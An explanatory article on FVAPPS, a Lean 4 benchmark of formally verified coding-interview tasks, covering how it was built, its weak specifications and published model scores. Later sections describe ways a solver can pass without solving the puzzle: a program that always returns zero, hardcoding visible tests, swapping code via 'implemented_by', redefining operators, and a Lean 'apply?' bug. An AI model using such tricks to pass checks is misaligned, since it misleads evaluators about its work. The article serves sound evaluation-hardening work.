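# FVAPPS: coding-interview problems as Lean 4 tasks for formally verified code generation

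## What an FVAPPS task asks for

FVAPPS (Formally Verified Automated Programming Progress Standards) is a benchmark of 4,715 tasks for AI systems that write software. Each task pairs a coding-interview problem with a file in Lean 4, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. The file contains exact statements of what the program must do. The solver, usually a language model, has to supply the missing program and the proofs that it meets those statements.

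Quinn Dougherty, then at the Beneficial AI Foundation, an AI safety nonprofit, and Ronak Mehta, an independent researcher, released FVAPPS in February 2025. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to turn an older collection of Python puzzles called APPS into Lean files, as they describe in *Proving the Coding Interview* (Dougherty and Mehta, 2025). They presented the work in Ottawa on 3 May 2025 at LLM4Code, a workshop on language models for code at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE 2025). Their workshop abstract gives the number of tasks as 4,712, but the public dataset on Hugging Face has 4,715.

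### Tests and proofs

Programmers mostly rely on tests to check their code. They run the program on an input whose right answer they know and compare the output with that answer. For a function that should double a whole number, they might enter 3 and check that it returns 6. A pass is evidence only about 3, and the function could still be wrong for any of the infinitely many other whole numbers.

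*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced APPS, a collection of 10,000 puzzles from Codeforces, Kattis and similar sites where programmers set one another problems. It also includes 232,421 solutions by human programmers and 131,777 test cases. The easiest puzzles involve tasks like counting the vowels in a string, the middle level matches a technical job interview, and the hardest come from programming competitions. A model reads the English text and writes a Python program, which a script runs on the test cases.

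Some of these puzzles have only two test cases, and some require only a YES or NO answer, so a wrong program can pass by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand how often this happened with GPT-Neo 2.7B, one of the language models they tested. Of the programs that passed, 8 of the 12 for puzzles with two tests were wrong, as was 1 of the 6 for puzzles with three. They calculated that such lucky passes affected fewer than 1% of the two-test puzzles, which is a fair reason not to worry about them when ranking models. The share of passing programs that are wrong matters more to someone who wants to use one.

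In a property-based test, the programmer writes a general rule instead of individual examples, and a library generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. For the doubling function, the rule could be that the answer is always even. The method began with QuickCheck, a Haskell library, as Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019) recounts. Hypothesis does the same job in Python. These tests cover inputs that nobody thought of, but still only finitely many.

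Formal verification removes that last limit. The Lean tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* defines it as the use of logic and computation to establish claims expressed in precise mathematical terms. For a program, the claim is that it meets its specification, the formal statement of what it must do. An example is "for every whole number n, the double of n is even." A person or a model writes a proof, and a machine checks every step. The claim then holds for every input it covers.

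The theorems in FVAPPS come from property-based tests. Dougherty and Mehta had the model write these tests for each puzzle and then restate the properties they check in Lean, where a solver has to prove them for all inputs.

### How to read a Lean file

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its underlying theory puts programs and proofs into one system, as the Lean handbook *Functional Programming in Lean* explains, so a single file can hold a program, a claim about it and the proof of the claim. Here is the doubling function:

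```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem double_even (n : Nat) : double n % 2 = 0 := by
  unfold double
  omega
```

The keyword `def` introduces a program. This one takes an input `n` of type `Nat`, the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and returns a `Nat`. The code follows `:=`. The keyword `theorem` introduces a claim in the same layout, with a name, the variables, the claim (the remainder of `double n` on division by 2 is 0), and the proof after `:=`. The proof first replaces `double n` with its definition, `n + n`, then uses `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic on whole numbers, to prove the rest.

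Lean checks the proofs when it compiles the file and reports an error if a step does not follow. If the file compiles without errors or warnings, Lean's kernel, the part of the system that checks finished proofs, has accepted the proof of each theorem. Nobody has to read the proof to trust it, but somebody does have to read the theorem's statement, because Lean cannot check whether it says what its author intended. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, makes the same distinction between having a valid proof and stating the intended theorem.

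The remaining keyword, `sorry`, stands in for a proof or program that the user has not yet written. The file still compiles, with a warning. Mathlib Manual's *Control flow*, part of the documentation for Lean's main mathematical library, describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder, useful for outlining a proof before filling in the parts.

If a Lean file compiles but still contains `sorry`, its statements are well formed, meaning that the names exist and the types fit together. Compiling shows that the claims are true of the program only when no `sorry` remains. VeriBench, another benchmark for Lean programs, gives the example of a small addition function that compiles and passes a few tests, although its two main theorems, that the order of the numbers does not matter and that the function really adds, are both still `sorry`. A `sorry` can also be in a helper result that a finished-looking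 proof relies on. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, detects this because its output includes `sorryAx` whenever the proof depends on a `sorry`.

An FVAPPS file is all outline. Every program to be written and every theorem to be proved ends in `sorry`.

### Sample 23: the election puzzle

The example in Dougherty and Mehta's paper is sample 23, which comes from a problem in an October 2019 Codeforces contest, *Educational Codeforces Round 75 (Rated for Div. 2)*. You want all n voters to vote for you. Each voter has two numbers, m and p. You can buy their vote for p coins, or get it for free once m other people vote for you. Free votes also count towards other voters' m, so buying one vote can set off a chain of free ones. The program must return the smallest number of coins needed to win every vote.

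Take three voters, written as (m, p): (1, 5), (2, 10) and (2, 8). There are few enough options to list.

| Buy | Cost | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | Nothing, since every voter waits for at least one other |
| Voter 1 | 5 | Voters 2 and 3 each wait for two votes and see only one |
| Voter 2 | 10 | Voter 1 joins, then voter 3 |
| Voter 3 | 8 | Voter 1 joins, then voter 2 |

Any two voters together cost at least 13, so the answer is 8, and buying the cheapest voter is a mistake. This is also the first test case in the contest, and a program that always returned the last voter's price would pass it.

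A fast method goes through each threshold m from highest to lowest. At each m, it adds the number of voters whose threshold is below m to the number already bought. If the total is less than m, it buys the cheapest remaining voters with threshold m or higher until the total reaches m. In the example, at m = 2, one voter has a lower threshold and none has been bought, so the total is one short. The method buys the cheaper of voters 2 and 3 for 8. At m = 1, that purchase is enough, so the total cost is 8.

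In the FVAPPS file, the program appears as a single line:

```lean
def solve_elections (n : Nat) (voters : List (Nat × Nat)) : Nat := sorry
```

This is the function's signature. It fixes the inputs, a number `n` and a list of pairs with m first and p second, and the output, a natural number. The worked case would be `solve_elections 3 [(1, 5), (2, 10), (2, 8)]`, and a correct program returns 8 for it. Four theorems follow in the file. In plain words:

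- For every `n` and every list of voters, the result is zero or more.
- For every `n` and every list of voters, the result is at most the sum of all the prices.
- For every `n` and every list in which each voter's first number is zero, the result is zero.
- For the single voter (0, 5), the result is zero.

For the three voters above, the first two come down to 8 ≥ 0 and 8 ≤ 23, and the third does not apply, because nobody's first number is zero. The fourth theorem looks like this in Lean:

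```lean
theorem solve_elections_single_zero_vote : solve_elections 1 [(0, 5)] = 0 := sorry
```

This theorem has no variables, so it is a unit test written as a theorem, and running the program on that one input would settle it. The other three cover all inputs, including ones the contest ruled out. Codeforces limited inputs to at most 5,000 voters, prices between 1 and a billion, and thresholds smaller than the number of voters, but the Lean file includes none of these limits. It also doesn't require `n` to match the length of the list, so a proof of the second theorem has to cover the case where `n` is 7 and the list has three voters. A solver may do best to ignore `n` and use the list's length.

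### What the solver returns

The solver receives the English text of the puzzle and the Lean file. It must replace every `sorry` with code after each `def` and a proof after each `theorem`, then return the file with the statements unchanged. The median task has four theorems. Many tasks also contain a few extra definitions as helpers for the solution or for one of the theorems. The Lean Language Reference recommends much the same arrangement for judging proofs from an untrusted source. A "challenge" file has `sorry` in place of the proofs and any definitions the other party has to write, and a separate solution file is compared with it.

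Unlike someone proving theorems about finished code, the solver in FVAPPS chooses the program, and that choice largely decides how hard the proofs will be. Nobody can prove the second theorem, the upper bound, while `solve_elections` is still `sorry`, because there is no code to reason about. If the solver writes the fast method, the proof has to follow the list of voters through every purchase and show that the program never counts any voter's price twice. A much cruder program could try every possible set of voters to buy, play out the chain for each set, and return the lowest cost that wins everybody. Buying all the voters is one of those sets, so the lowest cost cannot exceed the sum of all the prices. That is nearly the whole argument, though the Lean proof would need more detail.

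The crude program would be useless in the contest because it would never finish with 5,000 voters. Its speed does not matter in FVAPPS, because the four theorems are about what the program returns, not how long it takes. This is one of the larger differences from writing code against unit tests, where a script has to run the program and wait for an answer.

Unlike APPS, FVAPPS also gives the solver the complete list of requirements from the start. An APPS prompt contains the English text and perhaps a line of starter code, but not the test cases that determine the model's score.

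Unlike Python, Lean accepts an ordinary recursive function, one that calls itself, only if it can determine that the calls end or the programmer proves that they do. So even the `def` can require a proof. The keyword `partial` removes this requirement, but proofs then can't use the function's definition, so very little can be proved about it.

The English text describes the puzzle to the solver, but Lean doesn't use it. A program passes if it satisfies every theorem in the file, even if it doesn't solve the puzzle.

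## How the tasks were made and how strong their specifications are

A pass on FVAPPS is only as meaningful as the theorems the program must satisfy. Dougherty and Mehta used a language model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write the theorems, and ran its output through several automatic checks. The checks are reasonably good at removing malformed or false theorems, but they do not remove true theorems that are weak. For example, a program can satisfy all four theorems of sample 23 without using the voter data.

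### The five stages

In each of the pipeline's first four stages, the model writes a file and a script runs it. If there is an error, the script sends the message back and asks for a new version, until the file runs cleanly or the model has no attempts left. The model gets five attempts in each of the first three stages and ten in the fourth. The fifth stage doesn't use the model. Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods and AI safety, called this loop "the minimum viable scaffold" in *January February 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), though the workshop's reviewers counted the pipeline as a research contribution too.

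The first stage cleans the APPS data. For each puzzle, the pipeline picks one of the human solutions, turns it into a Python function and puts it in a file with the test cases. The test cases become assertions, which raise an error if the function returns the wrong answer.

In the second stage the model writes property-based tests for the function, and pytest, a standard Python tool, runs them. For the election puzzle, such a test could look like this:

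```python
@given(st.lists(st.tuples(st.integers(0, 100), st.integers(1, 100))))
def test_upper_bound(voters):
    assert solve_elections(len(voters), voters) <= sum(p for m, p in voters)
```

The first line uses the Hypothesis library to generate lists of voters, with thresholds from 0 to 100 and prices from 1 to 100. The last line checks that the answer is no more than the sum of all the prices. If the function fails this check on any list, pytest reports the failure and the model has to revise the file.

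In the third stage, the model restates the properties as Lean theorems, with `sorry` in place of each proof, and Lean checks that the file compiles. The Python test above corresponds to the second theorem of sample 23, which omits the test's ranges for the numbers.

The fourth stage checks whether a working program can be written for the task. A script converts the Python assertions into Lean tests, without help from the model. The tests use a Lean command, `#guard_msgs`, that compares the output of a line with the output written above it. For the three voters from the worked example, a test would be:

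```lean
/-- info: 8 -/
#guard_msgs in
#eval solve_elections 3 [(1, 5), (2, 10), (2, 8)]
```

The model also translates the human-written Python solution into Lean, and the task passes if the translation passes the tests. Dougherty and Mehta left these translations out of the published tasks because including them would give away half the answer.

The fifth stage tests the theorems against the translated Lean program. Plausible, a Lean library for property-based testing, generates inputs and looks for one that makes a theorem false. Dougherty and Mehta filtered out whatever failed.

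The loop needed few repairs for most tasks. Of the 4,715 tasks that came out of the third stage, 1,963 had Python tests that ran cleanly on the first draft, and 1,735 had Lean theorems that compiled on the first draft. The model made an average of 0.846 repairs to the Python tests and 1.188 to the Lean file. The Python tests took five repairs on 35 tasks, and the Lean file took five on 111. The averages leave out every puzzle on which the model ran out of attempts, so they understate the difficulty.

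Few puzzles can have failed that way. FVAPPS comes from the training half of APPS, according to *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), a later collection of verification tasks that Dougherty co-wrote. That half has 5,000 puzzles, so if the pipeline ran on all of them, it lost only 285 in the first three stages. Bursuc and colleagues used the test half for their new tasks because its puzzles are generally harder and have more tests. FVAPPS therefore draws on puzzles that are generally easier and have fewer tests, which makes its fourth stage less demanding than it could have been. Dougherty and Mehta's published code uses the training half by default but also accepts the test half, so anyone who can pay for a model could run it on that half.

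### What the quality labels mean

Each task has a label showing how many checks it passed. The levels are nested, so every task that passed Plausible had also passed the unit tests. Dougherty and Mehta give cumulative totals for the levels, but in their table of results they count each task once, under the highest level it reached. Subtracting successive totals gives the number of tasks that stopped at each level.

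| Highest level reached | What the task passed | Tasks that stopped here | Tasks that got at least this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | Lean accepts the theorem statements | 2,626 | 4,715 |
| Guarded | A Lean program also passes the unit tests | 1,006 | 2,089 |
| Guarded and plausible | Plausible also finds no counterexample | 1,083 | 1,083 |

A task is labeled guarded only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a working Lean program for it within ten attempts. As Dougherty and Mehta point out, the label therefore selects for programs that were easy for this model, not just for better-written tasks. An unguarded task may have good theorems but a program that was too hard to translate.

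Almost half of the guarded tasks failed at the Plausible stage. This suggests that many of the unguarded tasks, on which nobody ran Plausible, also contain false theorems. Those tasks may still be solvable, because Plausible tests the theorems only on the model's translation, and the solver can write a different program. For example, if a theorem requires the answer 0 for an empty list and the translation returns 1, Plausible rejects the theorem, but a solver can satisfy it by returning 0.

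Other theorems are false for every program, and a task that contains one is unsolvable. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The statement that a − b + b always equals a is therefore true for Python's integers but false for Lean's natural numbers, where 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found this kind of subtraction error in two of the five Lean mathematics benchmarks they audited. Lean compiles such a statement because every name and type in it is correct. Plausible should quickly find a counterexample to a − b + b = a.

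For 3,632 tasks, 77% of the benchmark, the pipeline provides no evidence that a single program can satisfy all of a task's theorems. The other 1,083 are the safer choice for anyone who wants to avoid unsolvable tasks. Dougherty and Mehta describe these as solvable and well stated with the highest probability possible short of a full proof. That is a fair description of whether the theorems are true, but the pipeline doesn't check whether they require enough of a program.

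### Why weak theorems get through

Plausible can't reject a weak theorem, because the correct program satisfies it on every input and there is no counterexample to find. The same is true of a theorem with a condition that never holds. Every check on the theorems gets easier to pass as they get weaker. For example, a theorem that 0 equals 0 would compile, and Plausible would never refute it. The repair loop may make the specifications weaker, since the model can fix a failing property test by replacing the property with a less demanding one. Dougherty and Mehta don't report how often the model did this.

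Translating a property from Python to Lean can also make it trivial. Python's integers can be negative, so a test that the cost is never below zero could expose a bug. In the Lean file for sample 23, the result has type `Nat`, which has no negative numbers, so the first theorem is true of any program. *FVSpec* (2026), which describes a later dataset of Lean theorems made from property tests on GitHub, reports a more extreme case. Its pipeline sometimes gave the function under test the type `Unit`, which has only one value, so the theorem became trivial.

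A false theorem makes the solver look worse than it is, while a weak one makes it look better because the task is still valid but easier than its author intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues classify missing requirements in the mathematics benchmarks the same way.

### The program that always returns zero

In May 2025, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, a smaller benchmark with specifications written by hand, published this solution to sample 23:

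```lean
def solve_elections (n : Nat) (voters : List (Nat × Nat)) : Nat := 0
```

It ignores both inputs and returns 0. All four theorems are true of it, and each proof takes one line.

| Theorem | What it becomes for this program | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| The result is zero or more | 0 ≥ 0 | `Nat.zero_le _` |
| The result is at most the sum of all the prices | 0 ≤ the sum | `Nat.zero_le _` |
| If every voter's first number is zero, the result is zero | 0 = 0, whatever the condition | `fun _ => rfl` |
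| For the single voter (0, 5), the result is zero | 0 = 0 | `by rfl` |

`Nat.zero_le` is a library theorem that zero is less than or equal to every natural number, and `rfl` proves an equation when both sides compute to the same value. A file with this program and these proofs contains no `sorry`, and Lean accepts it.

For the voters (1, 5), (2, 10) and (2, 8), the program returns 0, but the correct answer is 8. The program still satisfies all four theorems because none of them requires a positive result. Two set limits that zero always meets, and the other two cover cases where zero is the right answer.

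A program that counted the same voter's price twice could violate the second theorem, and one that charged for voters who come free would violate the third. The theorems would be reasonable property tests to run alongside ordinary unit tests, but as the entire specification they leave out the point of the puzzle, which is to find the cheapest purchase that works.

A specification that excluded the zero program would have to define what "works" means. Start with the set of voters you buy. Add every voter whose threshold the current number of votes meets, then repeat until nobody new joins. The purchase works if everyone has joined by the end. The result must then meet two conditions:

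- The cost is achievable: some purchase that works costs exactly this much.
- No cheaper purchase works: every purchase that works costs at least this much.

Zero fails the first condition for the three voters, because buying nobody is the only purchase that costs nothing, and it wins no votes. A program that always returned the sum of the prices would pass the first condition, since buying everyone works, but fail the second, because 23 is more than 8. Together the two conditions allow only one answer for each list, because if two different numbers met the first, the larger would fail the second.

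This specification would also make the task much harder, because the solver would have to prove a claim about every possible purchase. For the fast method, that means proving that buying the cheapest remaining voters at each threshold is never a mistake. The crude program that tries every set of voters would be easier to verify, because it does almost exactly what the two conditions describe.

Thakur and colleagues report that specifications like this took them an average of 25 minutes each to write and another 15 to review. At that rate, 4,715 tasks would take more than 3,000 hours. Dougherty and Mehta instead generated their theorems automatically and accepted that some would be weak.

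### How common the problem is

Before CLEVER came out, Dougherty and Mehta acknowledged in their paper that even theorems in the top quality level may describe properties nobody wants, be vacuous, or together fail to cover everything a programmer would ask for. They checked some tasks from that level by hand and found no systematic failures. This is mildly reassuring about that level, which makes up a quarter of the benchmark, but doesn't apply to the rest.

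CLEVER and VERINA, another hand-curated Lean benchmark, both criticised FVAPPS. Dougherty didn't dispute the criticism, and later described the two benchmarks in *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) as patching some of FVAPPS's issues, "especially around completeness of specification synthesis".

It is unclear how many tasks have a solution as trivial as the zero program. Thakur and colleagues call the specifications "often easily hackable", but their appendix demonstrates this only for this one task. After running models on 4,006 of the tasks, Bursuc and colleagues report the FVAPPS results separately because its specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. They also read a small random sample of successful solutions from all their sources, in three programming languages, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated.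 Those figures combine several benchmarks, so they don't give a rate for FVAPPS.

Some FVAPPS tasks require more than sample 23 does. Bursuc and colleagues mention one in which the solver must write the insert and remove operations of a heap, a data structure that returns its smallest or largest item first, and prove that removing the items one by one gives a sorted list. This is a substantial property, but it still needs a companion theorem that the heap keeps the items put into it, because a program that discarded everything would return an empty list, which is sorted.

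A more systematic way to find weak specifications is to break a correct program on purpose and test whether the theorems still hold. *P³* (2026) does this for a benchmark built from software libraries, altering working implementations and measuring how often the candidate specification rejects the changed behaviour. A language model also reviews each specification for tautologies, duplicates and statements that don't depend on the function. Sample 23 would do badly on both checks, because all four of its theorems hold even for the zero program, which is a drastic alteration, and the first holds for any function with that signature. FVAPPS has no such check, but a user could add one for the guarded tasks by regenerating the Lean solutions and altering them.

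### What the unit tests add

An easier remedy is to use the Lean unit tests that the pipeline has already made. In the test with three voters, the correct output is 8, so the zero program fails. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge this protection, but they give the number of tasks guarded by tests as 1,083. In fact, 2,089 tasks passed the tests, and 1,083 of those also passed Plausible.

The tests only help if the evaluator runs them. They aren't in the Lean file that Dougherty and Mehta show for sample 23, so a solver can complete that file without encountering them. In *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), Dougherty asked readers with access to Harmonic's system Aristotle to try it on FVAPPS and to append the unit tests, adding "that's like the hardest part of the benchmark". Dougherty and Mehta's paper doesn't give the quality level of sample 23, so an evaluator would need to look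 it up in the dataset before using the sample as a test case. On an unguarded task, a failed test is harder to interpret, because no Lean program has been shown to pass.

Tests are also weaker if the solver can see them. A program that returns 8 for that exact list of voters and 0 for everything else passes the test above and still satisfies all four theorems. Bursuc and colleagues describe hiding unit tests from the model for this reason and running them on the finished program. The solver then has to work out the puzzle from the English text, though a wrong program can still pass by luck, as some did in APPS.

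Published scores don't always make clear which rule applied. Bursuc and colleagues write in their results section that they did not apply the FVAPPS unit tests, but they write in an appendix that they did.

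## Running the benchmark and reading the scores

Two groups have published scores on FVAPPS. Dougherty and Mehta tested two models in November 2024 and counted the theorems they proved. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models in September 2025 and counted the tasks they finished. These are different measures, so the top results, 30% and 38% respectively, don't show how much models improved between the two tests.

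### The 2024 baseline

Dougherty and Mehta tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had written the tasks, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 101 randomly chosen tasks (100, according to their abstract) with 406 theorems in total. They used Lean 4.12.0 and one fixed version of Mathlib.

Each model received the English puzzle, the Lean file, some worked examples and notes on Lean 4 features that its training data might have wrong. Errors went back to the model, as in the pipeline that made the tasks. Neither model could fill in a whole file at once, so each first wrote the program, in at most 25 rounds, and then worked on each theorem separately, in at most 50.

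| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Programs completed, of 101 tasks | 94 | 71 |
| Theorems proved, of 406 | 121 (30%) | 74 (18%) |

Some of the gap between the models comes from missing programs. At an average of four theorems per task, Sonnet had programs for tasks with roughly 376 theorems and proved 32% of them, while Gemini had programs for tasks with roughly 284 theorems and proved 26%.

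A completed program was one that compiled. The procedure doesn't include the unit tests, so some of the 94 may give wrong answers.

Dougherty and Mehta also tried DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, an open model trained to write Lean proofs, but had no success with it. They suspect that the ability to revise an answer matters more on this benchmark than fluency in Lean.

### What the models proved

Dougherty and Mehta sorted the successes among the first two theorems of each task by how much they required. Counting the entries in their appendix gives these totals:

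| Kind of success | Sonnet | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Easy branch of an `if` | 12 | 7 |
| Effectively a unit test | 6 | 1 |
| A natural number is not negative | 10 | 1 |
| Trivial in some other way | 9 | 10 |
| Nontrivial | 9 | 5 |
| Bug | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 52 | 26 |

The counts are approximate because the lists contain errors. For example, task 2459 appears three times under Sonnet, although each task should contribute at most two theorems.

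For both models, fewer than one in five of these successes were nontrivial. If the same share held for all 121 of Sonnet's proofs, about 21 would be nontrivial, or 5% of the theorems it attempted. Many of the rest, such as the proof that a natural number is at least zero (the first theorem of sample 23), needed correct Lean syntax but little reasoning.

Some of the successes should not have counted. Dougherty and Mehta call two groups of them completely spurious, and these make up 12 of Sonnet's 52 entries. The first group is bugs. In the second, a single value replaced a variable, which seems to be what they mean by "effectively a unit test". For example, a theorem about every list of voters would become a claim about one list.

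For the second theorem in task 3078, Gemini's output included a comment that the theorem was untrue, while Sonnet's included a nontrivial proof. Both could have been right, because the theorem was applied to each model's own program.

### Ten hours on the election puzzle

One person spent ten hours on sample 23. They finished the program, which required proofs that two recursive functions terminate, but proved none of the theorems. When they tried to unfold those functions inside a proof, Lean ran out of stack space. Dougherty and Mehta concluded that a full human baseline was not feasible.

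That is one person and one task, so it is weak evidence of what a Lean expert could do. It also measures the difficulty of actually solving the puzzle, since the program that always returns zero needs only one-line proofs.

Sonnet spent 100 rounds on the second theorem, the upper bound, and failed too. Its program was in a style that it used for many tasks, which starts with `Id.run do` and allows loops and changing variables, as in Python. This style makes proofs harder. Here are two programs that add up a list of prices:

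```lean
def total : List Nat → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | p :: ps => p + total ps

def totalLoop (prices : List Nat) : Nat := Id.run do
  let mut sum := 0
  for p in prices do
    sum := sum + p
  return sum
```

The first is recursive. The total of an empty list is 0, and the total of a longer list is its first price plus the total of the rest. Induction is the natural way to prove that if no price is above 100, the total is at most 100 times the length of the list. You prove the claim for the empty list, then show that if it holds for a list, it still holds with one more price in front, because the new price adds at most 100 to the total and exactly 100 to the limit. These two steps match the two lines of the program.

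The same argument fails for the loop. After the first price `p`, the loop continues with `sum` equal to `p`, but the induction hypothesis only covers loops that start from 0. You have to find and prove a more general claim, which is that a loop starting from any value `s` ends with at most `s` plus 100 times the length. Lean also translates the `for` loop into a call to a library function, so the proof has to deal with that function. Sonnet's election program tracks the best cost so far and calls a helper function inside the loop, so its proof needs a more complicated claim.

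Dougherty and Mehta expected future solutions either to contain unwieldy proofs about such loops or to use programs structured for induction. Lean has since added `mvcgen`, a tool for the first approach that breaks a claim about a program with loops into smaller claims to prove. According to slides from Lean (2026), this method has not scaled well in proof assistants so far.

Proving also remains harder than programming in newer systems. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports results on two other benchmarks for a system that writes verified programs with loops. As the system made more calls to the model, its success on tests approached 100%, while its success on proofs rose much more slowly.

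### Problems in the 2024 tables

Dougherty and Mehta also split their results by quality level:

| Highest level reached | Tasks | Sonnet successes | Gemini successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 69 | 41 (59%) | 28 (41%) |
| Guarded | 18 | 12 (67%) | 11 (61%) |
| Guarded and plausible | 14 | 7 (50%) | 4 (29%) |
| Total | 101 | 60 (59%) | 43 (43%) |

*Proving the Coding Interview* concludes that the guarded and plausible tasks were somewhat more likely to be solvable. Its results don't support this, because both models had their lowest success rate on those tasks. The results also don't show that those tasks are harder, because there are only 14 of them and a single task changes the rate by seven percentage points.

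The table lists 60 successes for Sonnet and 43 for Gemini but doesn't define a success. It probably means a task with at least one proved theorem. It is very unlikely to mean a finished task, because 60 tasks with four theorems each would need about 240 proofs, and Sonnet produced 121. But the text gives the number of tasks with at least one proved theorem as 43 for Sonnet and 23 for Gemini. These smaller numbers may cover only the first two theorems of each task, since the appendix lists 42 different tasks for Sonnet and 23 for Gemini.

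The paper has a similar conflict over sample 23. According to the text, Sonnet completed the program, but according to a note in the appendix, it failed after 50 attempts. None of this affects the counts of 121 and 74 theorems. But the 60 and 43 should not be quoted as solved tasks, and Dougherty and Mehta don't report how many tasks either model finished.

### The 2025 run

Bursuc and colleagues used 4,006 of the 4,715 tasks and excluded the other 709, which failed their checks on compiling, formatting and quality. They ran Lean 4.23.0-rc2, which is much newer than the version used to build FVAPPS, so some of the excluded files may simply have stopped compiling.

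Each model had five attempts at each task and received Lean's error messages after each failure. It returned one piece of text for each `sorry`, and a script inserted the pieces into the original file. To pass, the model had to complete the whole file without `sorry`, new axioms or other known ways around the proof checker.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% |
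| GPT-5 mini | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1% |
| Grok Code | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% |
| Solved by at least one model | 41.8% |

GPT-5 solved about 1,520 tasks, and the other eight models together added only about 150 more.

It is hard to tell how many of these solutions solve the puzzle, because Bursuc and colleagues contradict themselves about whether they applied the unit tests. They also write that models doing vericoding get no English description, though they allow documentation as an optional part of a task. If they left out the description here, a model could only guess the puzzle from the names and theorems in the Lean file, and would have had little chance of passing hidden tests. The score of 38% therefore fits better with their statement that they didn't apply any tests.

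### Why 30% and 38% can't be compared

Suppose two models each attempt two tasks with four theorems per task. The first proves two theorems in each task, while the second proves all four in one task and none in the other. Both have proved 50% of the theorems, but the first has finished no tasks and the second has finished half of them. A model with a 30% chance of proving each theorem, independently of the others, would finish a four-theorem task less than 1% of the time. Successful proofs tend to cluster in the easier tasks, so Sonnet's task completion rate in 2024 was probably higher, but the theorem count alone isn't enough to calculate it.

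The procedures also differed. In 2024 the model wrote its final program before attempting the proofs, then had up to 50 rounds for each theorem. In 2025 it had only five attempts at the program and proofs together, but it could change the program to make the proofs easier. This is a large advantage when the theorems are weak, because the model can switch to a trivial program that satisfies them.

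Yao (2026) found in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that the setup can matter as much as the model. On 423 Lean tasks from other sources, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% with its reasoning mode off and a procedure close to that of Bursuc and colleagues. When it could reason, remember its earlier attempts and search Mathlib, it solved 60.3% with a limit of ten calls per task and 95.0% with 50.

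Yao also found that the original procedure's script reads only the first block of code in an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more than one block in 54% of its answers, often a draft followed by a correction, which the script ignored. The older Claude models may have lost points on FVAPPS in the same way.

No score for a 2026 model on FVAPPS is known. Yao left the benchmark out, along with others whose specifications were translated automatically or came partly from code collected on GitHub. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean, describes FVAPPS but tests models on CLEVER. Dougherty asked for a test of Aristotle on FVAPPS in *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, but no result seems to have been published. Given the jump Yao measured, a current model with good tools would probably score well above 38%.

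### What a sound evaluation needs

"Checked in Lean" means that Lean accepted a proof of the formal statement in the file, but that statement can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles as a statement but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In FVAPPS the statements come with the task, so any mistakes in them don't come from the solver. The evaluator still has to make sure that the solver proved those statements and that Lean checked the proofs.

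The evaluator should pin the versions of Lean and Mathlib and report them. Changing versions can have little effect on finished proofs. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) reports that two versions of Lean gave the same verdict on 98.9% of 23,092 proof attempts by one model. Of the 259 verdicts that changed, 247 went from valid to invalid under the newer version.

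Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let the tactic `apply?` report success without a properly checked proof. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. FVAPPS was built with Lean 4.12.0, so a new evaluation should use 4.20.0 or later and list any task files that no longer compile.

The theorem statements must stay the same. A simple way to protect them is to insert the solver's text into the original file, as Bursuc and colleagues did. If the solver returns a whole file, the evaluator can follow *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra benchmarks whose checks require the original definitions and statements to appear exactly and in order. But according to Lean's reference manual, code can change how Lean interprets a statement. For example, a solver could leave a theorem's text alone and give `<=` a new meaning earlier in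 the file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend Comparator, a tool from the Lean community that compares a solution file with its challenge file.

No `sorry` may remain, and the evaluator should run `#print axioms` on every theorem in case its proof cites another theorem that is still unproved. Ordinary proofs depend on at most three axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The tactic `native_decide` adds another, which means trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise evaluators to ban or restrict the tactic. A solver might use it for theorems without variables, like the fourth one in sample 23.

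The evaluator should hide the unit tests from the solver and run them on the finished program. A solver could still cheat with the attribute `implemented_by`, which tells Lean to run one program in place of another while the proofs still refer to the original. It could prove the theorems about a program that always returns zero and have the tests run a different program that solves the puzzle. The evaluator should therefore reject this attribute and the similar `extern`. Submissions should also be compiled in a sandbox, as Xena's author did with a large AI-written proof, because AI-generated code could delete files.

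A report of FVAPPS results should give the share of theorems proved and the share of tasks finished at each quality level, with and without the unit tests. The drop in passes when the tests are added shows how many programs satisfy the theorems but don't solve the puzzle. Readers also need to know the number of attempts, the tools available and whether the model saw the English text.

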